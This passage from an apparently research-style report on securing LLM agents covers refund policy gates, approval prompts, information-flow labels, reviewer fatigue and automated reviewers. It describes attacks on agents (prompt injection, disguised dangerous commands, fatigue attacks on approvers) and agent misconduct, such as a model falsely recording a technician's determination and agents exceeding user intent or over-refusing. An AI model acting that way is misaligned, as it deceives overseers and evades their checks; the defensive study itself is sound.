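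Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, moved the decision out of the model. Their harness looks up each user's permissions before the model writes anything, gives each user a separate context, and checks every answer for protected information the user may not see. If it finds any, it replaces the answer with a refusal. On the tests devised by Yang and colleagues, it preserved privacy in all the access-control attacks with four models. It also raised the score for serving authorised users by between 0.28 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

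The improvement in service matters as much as the privacy result. A model that does not have to judge who deserves an answer has less reason to refuse everyone. But the final check searches for listed pieces of protected text, so its guarantee depends on the list. It works better for a known salary or password than for a fact the model could hint at in other words.

### What developers tell their models

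Developers also train models to recognise different levels of authority. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, set out a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, the developer's instructions second and the user's third. Quoted text and the results of tool calls have no authority of their own. Under this scheme, a customer cannot override the retailer's refund policy by telling the agent to ignore it.

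Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets an operator narrow what users may do, or widen it up to the operator's own permissions. If another AI agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval itself. Claude should check approvals with serious consequences against other information, particularly if the action is harmful or irreversible.

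The same reasoning applies to a customer who says that a supervisor has already agreed to her refund. Her claim is a reason to check the shop's records for the supervisor's decision, and if the decision is not there, the agent has no approval to act on. These are sensible rules, but a model may fail to follow them, as the agents in the simulated shop failed to follow an explicit policy, so the harness has to look up the supervisor's decision itself.

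### Putting the rules in the harness

A policy gate for refunds can be short. Let *c* be the customer who has logged in, *o* the order, *x* the proposed refund and *d* its destination. The gate allows the refund only if all three of these conditions hold:

- owner(*o*) = *c*
- 0 < *x* ≤ paid(*o*) − refunded(*o*)
- *d* ∈ *M*(*o*)

Here *M*(*o*) contains the payment methods used for the order and any gift cards that were on the customer's account before the conversation began. The model proposes *o*, *x* and *d*, but the harness takes *c* from the login session and everything else from the shop's database. In the conversation, the customer can change the result only by getting the model to propose a different refund, which the gate will check in the same way.

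The first condition prevents the agent from acting as a confused deputy. A broader safeguard is to give the agent the requester's rights instead of the operator's. When the agent looks up an order, the harness gives the database a credential that works only for the requesting customer's orders. If the model tries to look up someone else's order, the database rejects the query, even if the developer forgot to write a rule for that case.

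A refund requires more than the customer's own rights, because she has no right to withdraw money from the retailer's account. The retailer can keep the payment credential in a separate refund service, which applies the gate's rules and makes the payment itself. The agent can submit a request to the service but never holds the credential. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems like this, in which a custodian keeps the credentials, checks the grant and carries out only the operation that matches it. They also describe credentials that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes work to another agent.

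An impostor who has logged in has the account holder's rights, so running the email-change tool with the requester's rights does not stop them. The tool therefore needs another condition, such as confirmation from a contact address that was on the account before the request. The takeovers through Meta's assistant were possible because there was no such condition.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that covers many such cases at once by labeling each agent, tool and database with security attributes. It applies fixed policies to determine which combinations to allow, block or refer to the user. In a smart home, for example, a guest may leave a message, but only the owner may have the agent open the front door. SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks the researchers used and rarely interfered with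 legitimate work.

The paper defines an attack as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's intent, which fits a hostile user less well. A guest who asks the agent to open the door intends exactly that, so the definition taken literally would not count opening it as an attack. The protection in this case comes from the rule about guests and owners.

Gates also work better when actions have a fixed form. A refund call with separate fields for the order, amount and destination is easy to check. Calls to a tool that runs any database command are much harder to check, because the same payment could be written in many ways and a rule would have to cover them all. The retailer should give the agent a narrow refund tool whose destination field is a choice from *M*(*o*) instead of free text.

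A correctly formatted field can still contain a false statement. In the TACT-Bench shop, a customer wanted a replacement for a damaged $1,899 sofa without returning the original. The policy required a technician to declare the sofa a total loss first, but Mistral-Large-3 sent the replacement without a technician's visit and entered "technician total-loss determination" as the reason. The gate should have checked for the technician's report in a system that neither the customer nor the agent could write to.

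Users should not be able to trigger exceptions to some of these rules. An override button in the chat turns a limit into another confirmation prompt, which a hostile customer will click through. If the shop wants to allow exceptions, such as a goodwill credit, someone with authority over the shop's money must record the exception in advance so that the gate can check for it.

### How much a gate can stop

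Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured a harness of this kind on a computer where an agent could run commands and change files. The attacker is the agent itself, which either pursues a harmful goal or has been taken over through prompt injection. The study shows how hard it is for an agent to get a forbidden action past a gate, but it does not test whether the gate can distinguish an entitled customer from a dishonest one.

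The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions and 122 dangerous commands disguised to evade simple rules. The rest tamper with approvals or break part of the system to test whether it still refuses. The agent can submit either a plain command or a typed action with a named operation, full file paths and separate arguments.

When the agent could act directly, 98.3% of the 117 disguised attacks that could run succeeded. A gate that checked the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%. The full set of controls, which added typed actions, approvals tied to particular actions and an audit, reduced it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox run by the operating system reduced it to 7.7%.

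The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got through everything else, because it controlled which files a program could change no matter how the agent wrote the command. For a retailer, a comparable safeguard would be a payment account that cannot pay out more than the original purchase price, even if the refund gate has a bug.

The 7.7% came from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) succeeded. The close match is partly luck, because the five that succeeded were not the five the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area because the sandbox restricted deletions on only one disk volume. The overall reduction is credible, but a designer should not rely on the modelled result for any particular attack.

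The system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. None of these refusals came from the policy gate. The gate and the sandbox enforced different rules, so users had legitimate work refused. For instance, the gate allowed work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox permitted changes only in the current working folder. A retailer could make the same mistake by letting the gate approve refunds to gift cards that the payment system doesn't accept.

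Jing compared the harness with three models whose only safeguard was an instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action. On a smaller sample of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The models did better on ordinary tasks, failing to carry out at most one of 30. When asked about the same case five times, they gave the same answer every time in only about 50% to 70% of cases.

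These figures count requests for approval as approved. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls, and an honest person might have stopped some of those actions. Jing also counted actions that the gate held for approval as approved, so the comparison treats both sides alike. It is still a rough comparison because the samples were different.

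It is also right to assume that every approval request will be granted when the approver is hostile. An approval gate usually sorts actions into three groups: allow, ask and refuse. An approver who wants the harm will say yes when asked, so asking has the same effect as allowing, and the system blocks only the harmful actions it refuses outright.

### Users who may harm outsiders

The retailer's records help because the possible victim is the retailer or one of its account holders. Such records are of little use when a user wants help attacking someone else. The hackers who posed as security testers to use Claude Code were entitled to use their own computers, and no database on their side listed what they were allowed to do to the targets.

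A company that supplies a model can restrict the model's riskiest capabilities to people it has vetted. The company checks each applicant's identity, employer and purpose outside the conversation, and the harness then unlocks the capability for that account. In February 2026, OpenAI began such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which asks people doing high-risk security work to verify their identity. Users who claim to be security testers then need evidence, and a more convincing story is not a substitute.

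Vetting burdens honest users. Independent researchers and people in small organisations may find it harder to prove who they are, even when their work protects others. Broad restrictions would also repeat a problem found in SudoBench, where models often refused legitimate requests because the subject was sensitive. Restrictions should therefore cover specific capabilities, such as attacking a live network, and leave ordinary security advice open to everyone.

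Vetting also doesn't establish what someone will do after gaining access. An approved tester can turn against a client, and a thief can steal an approved account. Even for vetted users, access to a dangerous tool should depend on the target. A tester might have to register the client's systems first, and the harness would refuse to run the tool against anything else. The client would have to confirm the registration through a separate channel, so the people who could be harmed have a say before the agent acts.

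## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

After the policy gate refuses the actions the requester has no right to, the retailer must decide how to handle the rest. Some can run immediately, and others should wait for a person's approval. A few are too dangerous for the agent to carry out, even for a customer who is entitled to them, so the agent should refuse and direct her to another way to get them done.

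*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the harness first block any action on a forbidden list, then run any action on a safe list, and send the rest to a person for approval. A new tool that nobody has classified therefore needs approval before it runs. But this default helps only if the approver might say no. If the only available approver is the customer who made the request, the harness should refuse unclassified actions.

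### Criteria for sorting

Reversibility matters most, but an action is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time. The retailer can restore an old email address in seconds, but by the time anyone notices the change, an intruder may have reset the password and emptied the account's gift cards. The retailer can cancel unused store credit, but a refund to a card is hard to recover once the customer has spent it.

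When estimating the loss from an action, the retailer should include any later losses the action makes possible. Changing an account's email address causes no loss in itself, but it can give someone else control of the whole account. The retailer should also consider who would bear the loss, because that person has the strongest reason to refuse the action.

Another criterion is whether data leaves the organisation, since nobody can take back information that a stranger has read. Many systems let an agent read data without approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs in which agents can inspect logs and search documentation freely. That is reasonable when the user owns the data, but in the retailer's chat an order lookup could show a thief the account holder's home address. The lookup can still run without approval if the tool returns only the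 items and the delivery status.

Unusual requests deserve more scrutiny than routine ones. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends rating the risk of a request by the type of action and by signals such as the time of day, the requester's location and how often similar requests have arrived. It recommends using fixed rules for the rating, because text written by an attacker could cause a language model to rate a request as low-risk. This is a particular concern in a customer chat, where a hostile user writes much of the text the model reads.

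*PegasusAI Studio* also lets its agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but requires them to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. Some files there control the agent's own permissions, so one unapproved edit could remove the need for later approvals. An email address has a similar role in the retailer's shop because it determines where future confirmations go, so the harness should treat a change of address as a change to the approval system.

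The table applies these criteria to the support agent. The dollar limits are only examples.

| Proposed action | Main danger | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | An impostor learns private details | Run, but leave out the address |
| Refund $80 to the original card, with no other recent refunds | A small loss to the retailer | Run after the customer confirms the details |
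| Refund $1,200, or make a fourth refund in a month | A large or repeated loss to the retailer | Wait for an employee |
| Change the email address when the old one still works | The account holder loses the account | Wait for confirmation through the old address |
| Change the email address when the customer says the old one no longer works | The same loss, with no one to confirm | Refuse in the chat and refer the customer to account recovery |

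The $80 refund never reaches an employee, so the retailer accepts some small losses to fraud.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

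Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources each file came from. Before a consequential action, it compares that history with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if evidence is missing, unknown. The harness blocks violations and unknowns. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Using it to block actions reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

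In this design the user writes the restrictions, and a hostile user would leave them out, so the retailer has to supply its own. It also has to apply them to a customer's whole history, because otherwise a customer who knows that refunds over $500 go to an employee for approval can ask for three refunds of $400.

### The value of one review

Whether an action is worth reviewing depends partly on whether the approver wants the harm. Suppose a proposed action is harmful with probability *p*, and a harmful action causes a loss *L* if carried out. The approver wants a share *h* of the harmful actions and approves all of those. The approver catches a share *d* of the rest (the catch rate), so a review prevents an expected loss of *p*(1 − *h*)*dL*.

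Each review costs *c* in time and effort. Approvers also refuse some legitimate actions by mistake. If *f* is this false refusal rate and *V* is the value of a legitimate action, mistaken refusals cost (1 − *p*)*fV* on average. Compared with letting the action run, one review is worth:

*p*(1 − *h*)*dL* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*fV*

These figures are invented, except for the catch rate. One action in 1,000 is harmful, so *p* = 0.001, and each harmful action costs *L* = $5,000. A review costs *c* = $0.25, the approver wrongly refuses *f* = 1% of legitimate actions, and each legitimate action is worth *V* = $5. The catch rate, *d* = 0.136, comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which reports how often testers stopped a dangerous command during a coding session.

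If the approver wants none of the harmful actions (*h* = 0), the review prevents an expected loss of $0.68. Subtracting $0.25 for the review and about $0.05 for mistaken refusals leaves a net benefit of about $0.38. If the approver wants 80% of the harmful actions, the prevented loss falls to about $0.14 while the costs stay the same, so each review loses about $0.16. With these figures, a review costs more than it saves once the approver wants more than about 56% of the harmful actions.

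| Approver | Share of harm the approver wants (*h*) | Value of one review | Smallest loss *L* that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest user | 0 | +$0.38 | about $2,200 |
| An employee who occasionally colludes | 0.05 | +$0.35 | about $2,300 |
| The requester, when most harm is deliberate | 0.8 | −$0.16 | about $11,000 |
| A thief asked to confirm their own takeover | 1 | −$0.30 | none |

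Designers often require approval only for the actions that could cause the largest losses. This works when the approver is honest, because catching a harmful action is more valuable when the possible loss is larger. But an approver who wants all of the harm won't stop any of it, so the review isn't justified however large the possible loss is.

Refusing every action of this kind is worth *pL* − (1 − *p*)*V*, or half a cent per action with these figures. If the approver is honest, asking is clearly the best choice. At *h* = 0.8, running every action and refusing every action are worth about the same, and asking the requester is worse than either.

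### How far to trust the estimate

The review cost is plausible. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions. The median decision time ranged from 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a 30-second decision costs $0.25.

The false refusal rate is less certain. Those volunteers refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests. At 10%, even an honest approver's review would lose about $0.07 in the example. However, half of the experiment's requests were malicious, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be in a shop where one request in 1,000 is harmful. More suspicious reviewers also catch more harm, so a designer should measure *d* and *f* together, on the retailer's own requests.

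*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proposes a simpler rule, under which an agent asks for help whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). In the example, the agent would ask whenever the chance of harm exceeded one in 20,000. The rule assumes that asking a person removes the error, so in the formula *h* = 0, *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. On that assumption, the same review would be worth $4.75, compared with a loss of $0.16 when the approver wants most of the harm.

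*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so the threshold for requesting approval has to depend on how many requests the reviewer has already handled. In this model, asking about a trivial action makes the reviewer less likely to catch a serious one later.

The chance that one error will cause others is a reason to review more actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the expected harm from an action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it. Letting every action run without review would be best if errors didn't spread, but if unreviewed errors cause further errors in later actions, it is best to review about a fifth of the actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate from data.

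### Changing the approver

The variable *h* depends on the approver, so sending the same prompt to someone else can change the result. Suppose the retailer sends large refunds for approval to an employee who wants only 5% of the harmful ones, perhaps because a friend occasionally makes a false claim. If nothing else changes, the retailer gains about $0.35 per review instead of losing $0.16.

An employee's review will probably take longer than a customer's, because the employee has to read the claim and check the order, while the customer only has to glance at her own request. In the example, the employee's review saves money as long as it costs less than about $0.60, or roughly 70 seconds of work at $30 an hour. The retailer may also still need the customer to confirm that she asked for a refund.

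The difference is larger for the email-change tool, where *h* is 1 if the prompt is shown to a thief in the chat and close to 0 if it is sent to the account holder.

AWS's guide recommends the built-in confirmation in one of its agent products when "the end user of the application is also the approver", and a different workflow when the reviewer is someone else. It makes this distinction for technical reasons, but a designer who picks the built-in option because it takes less work also makes the requester the approver.

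### Whether models know when to ask

A developer could instead let the model decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well models make this decision. Its 156 short scenarios cover files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives the user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

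Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes to move a thumbnail image to the trash in one version and to delete it permanently in the other.

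Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently. At least two of them agreed on 149 scenarios, and Pochampally compared ten models' decisions with these majority labels. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted. Because the students often disagreed, these figures show how much the models differed from a small group's judgment and are not true error rates.

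Agreement with the students was also a poor measure of whether a model responded to what mattered. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for certain words, such as risky-sounding ones, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the intended difference in 46% to 71% of pairs. The models reacted strongly when the user had not requested the action, less consistently to higher stakes or permanent effects, and hardly at all to whether other people would see the result.

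Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than when it had only judged a proposed action. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of asking fell from 32.5% to 20.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action in advance. Still, how often a model says it would ask when judging proposed actions is a poor guide to how often it will ask in use.

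The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy settled the correct decision, scoring between 97.3% and 100%. They also made every decision correctly at 17 points adapted from the retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. These results look much better than those from TACT-Bench, where agents often broke a written policy, but nobody in Pochampally's rule tests tried to talk the model out of the rules.

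The retail decisions also depended on whether the user had confirmed the change. A model was correct if it waited for confirmation before acting, so a model that acted on a thief's confirmation would have earned full marks. The benchmark measures whether a model respects the user's wishes, but doesn't test whether it can judge whose wishes should count.

### Proving that some actions need no approval

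An operator can also reduce the number of approval prompts by identifying actions that a particular kind of attack could not have caused. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the agent uses it. One label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and another records who may read it.

When an agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of everything that went into it. Mixing trusted and untrusted text gives untrusted text. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The harness can then apply two rules:

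- A consequential action may run without approval if only trusted data influenced the decision to take it.
- Data may leave without approval if every recipient is allowed to read it.

An action that satisfies the relevant rule runs without a prompt. Others wait for a person, because the harness cannot prove them safe.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how many approvals this avoids. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, an agent running the model o3-mini needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding the labels reduced this to 32.4 without lowering the completion rate. The researchers then built Prudentia, an agent that takes the rules into account when planning, for example by avoiding untrusted text it does not need. It needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals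 than the basic agent.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, one approval can replace ten. This saves effort for an honest user who has read the email, but it also lets a careless or hostile user authorize all ten tasks at once.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the command line, where a command's effects are hard to predict. The system runs the command in isolation and records which files the command reads and which websites it contacts. It holds any changes to files in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the rules allow it and otherwise asks the user. It checks network requests before sending them, because nobody can undo a message that has reached another server.

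The tests used GPT-6.2 Sol. On 17 office-style tasks, approvals per completed task fell from 6.7 to 1.2, compared with a setup that required approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they fell from 9.7 to 0.4. Success rates also fell, from 96.1% to 88.2% on the office-style tasks and from 77.5% to 67.8% on Terminal-Bench. Some of the Terminal-Bench failures occurred because Flowsh stops every background process when a command ends, which an improved version might avoid.

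In 39 of 45 attacks, the first prompt the user saw was about the attack itself. A user who has not already clicked through several harmless prompts may be more likely to notice the attack, but the experiment did not test this, because its simulated approver always rejected the attack and approved everything else. Kim and colleagues say the effect on real people's decisions is still unknown.

### What the labels miss when the user is hostile

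Both systems assume that the user is honest. A customer's typed request counts as trusted, so the rule about trusted data would let a refund based on a false claim go through without an approval prompt. Correctly ruling out that an outsider planted the request doesn't protect against a customer who is lying.

Labelling the customer's messages as untrusted would fix this, but it would also remove most of the savings, because every refund starts with a customer's message. The retailer is better off using the labels only to defend against attacks by outsiders.

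The rule about who may read data is more useful against a hostile user if the harness applies it strictly. Flowsh's standard settings let a command send confidential data anywhere if only trusted data has influenced the command, so a dishonest employee could ask the agent to send confidential data to an outsider. Kim and colleagues note that an operator can remove this exception, though doing so leads to more approval prompts. The harness would then check whether the recipient may read the data, regardless of who asked to send it.

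In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, and at *h* = 0.8 the approver wants 8 of them. Reviewing every action loses about $1,640 in total. If labels reduced the number of prompts by a factor of 5.8, as Flowsh did on the office tasks, and the approver still saw the 2 harmful actions they didn't want, the reviews would gain about $840. The 8 harmful actions the approver wanted would still go through and cost $40,000.

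### The six agencies' rules on approval

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that system designers or operators, rather than the model, must decide which actions need human approval. Pochampally's results support that advice. The agencies want a person to approve any action that has a high impact or where an error would have serious consequences, including system resets, sending data out over the network and deleting critical records. They also advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive.

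The guidance also suggests that several agents should agree before an action with moderate stakes, and that a person should approve as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents may catch one agent's mistake, but it adds little if every agent relies on the same false claim from a customer.

The agencies take hostile requesters seriously. Their examples include an insider who asks for the firewall logs to be deleted, and they recommend checking that a caller belongs to a group allowed to give the order. They give much less attention to hostile approvers. They recommend separating duties between agents with different roles, such as one that reads data and one that acts on it, but they don't require the approver to be someone other than the requester.

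In their log example, the agencies say that the system should hold any request to delete logs until "reviewed and approved by a human". A company could fully comply with that rule and still show the approval prompt to the insider who asked for the deletion, since the insider is a human.

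## How reliably people and automated reviewers catch harmful actions

Well-meaning approvers will still let some harmful actions through, since they may misread approval prompts or stop reading them. Their catch rate is the most an approval step can achieve, because an approver who wants some of the harm will block fewer harmful actions.

The earlier calculation of one review's value used a catch rate of 13.6%. That figure comes from a test of Claude Code that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made automated review the default for individual and team subscribers.

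### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but nobody told them which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

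The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands (937), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

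Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than 6, so those commands were probably harder for people to catch too.

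### A habit of saying yes

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. This does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about taste or strategy rather than danger, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch harmful actions. It does show that the same people will push back when a question is about their own goals and is written in ordinary language.

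Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything the shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Users don't review commands that run without a prompt, so the catch rate across all commands is lower than the rate among prompted commands.

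Developers who take care in other parts of their work are not much more careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully read most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved something without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

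Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is probably not just that heavy users hear about more problems and also click through more prompts. The percentages are rough because they come from volunteers' self-reports, but they make it seem unlikely that a security briefing would be enough to get developers to review actions closely.

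For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had. The researchers warn that a run of approvals may be a sign of fatigue, so a harness should not treat it as a lasting preference. A hostile user could also easily exploit a harness that did so, by approving harmless actions until it stopped asking for approval.

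### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its own product. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which a safety classifier ought to recognise. The comparison gives no rate of false refusals for either side, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Willison found it easy to believe that auto mode beats constant prompting, but he noted that it still missed 11% of the commands and asked for independent confirmation.

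The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when to show the command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were actions nobody had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People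 who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

Some of the apparent misses in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. In one group of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 7 approved a public post.

The main reason for the difference is probably how often reviewers saw a bad action. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the participants' only task was to judge them. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and saw one bad command among dozens of routine ones. An employee who approves refunds all day, most of them legitimate, is more like Anthropic's testers.

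### Showing the reviewer what will happen

Even an attentive person can't make a good decision if the approval prompt leaves out important information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents damaged or leaked files, or could have. The reports covered 13 products. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information, with some reports having both problems.

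Approval prompts usually show the command the agent wants to run, but not its effects. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script, including commands the prompt doesn't show, such as one that deletes source files.

The collection shows what kinds of failure occur but can't show how often agents cause damage, because people mostly file public reports when something has gone wrong. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover.

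In the study of 80 volunteers described earlier, Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt leads to better decisions. They assigned 20 people to each of four approval screens. Everyone judged 12 requests from an agent. Six were legitimate, and six broke a restriction the user had set, such as a rule to send an auditor only summary totals.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller version also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of approval. It quoted the restriction, showed the pending action next to the file's history, and summarized the combined effect in a sentence or two. In one case, the summary was that the attachment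 came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen did not indicate whether this broke the restriction. The reviewer could open the records behind each statement.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
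| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts by consequence seemed to help further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with this arrangement than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation ran through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

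With the more informative screen, people refused more legitimate requests, took about twice as long as with the short description, and rated the work as more demanding. Nobody has shown that people would still read the fuller screen after about 200 legitimate requests in a day.

The statement of consequences also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues took it from the harness's record of events, never from the agent's account. For a $1,200 refund, the retailer should likewise show its employee the order, the delivery record and the customer's previous refunds directly from the database, because a summary written by the agent could repeat what a dishonest customer had told it.

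### Reviewers who tire, and customers who tire them

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the model of a tiring reviewer mentioned earlier, gives a formula for how attention declines. After reviewing *ℓ* requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. The reviewer catches every harmful action up to that point. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

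The simulation used 125 proposed actions, chosen to include many difficult cases, and a language model scored the risk of the ambiguous ones. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while the safest setting sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% for review and let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

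*Oversight Has a Capacity* presents this as modelling, not as a measurement of people. The result follows directly from the assumed shape of the curve. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable, whereas testers in Anthropic's study missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The model is useful for showing that the number of prompts is a safety setting, but its percentages should not guide design.

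The same simulation includes an attack on an honest approver, in which the attacker hides one malicious request in a stream of harmless ones and waits for the approver to tire. When the harness sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless requests. When it sent 26%, the attack began to work only after about 100.

A group of customers could try this on the retailer by filing many ordinary claims just before a false one. Limiting the number of claims per customer would help only if the retailer could tell that the accounts were connected. The retailer could also stop asking the employee to review small, well-documented refunds, so that the employee can focus on claims that need judgement.

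### How automated reviewers fail

An automated reviewer does not get bored, but it has other weaknesses. Claude Code's reviewer starts with a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, which reasons about them. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They do not see the agent's explanations, which could sway them towards approval, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

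An earlier version of the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions from Anthropic employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

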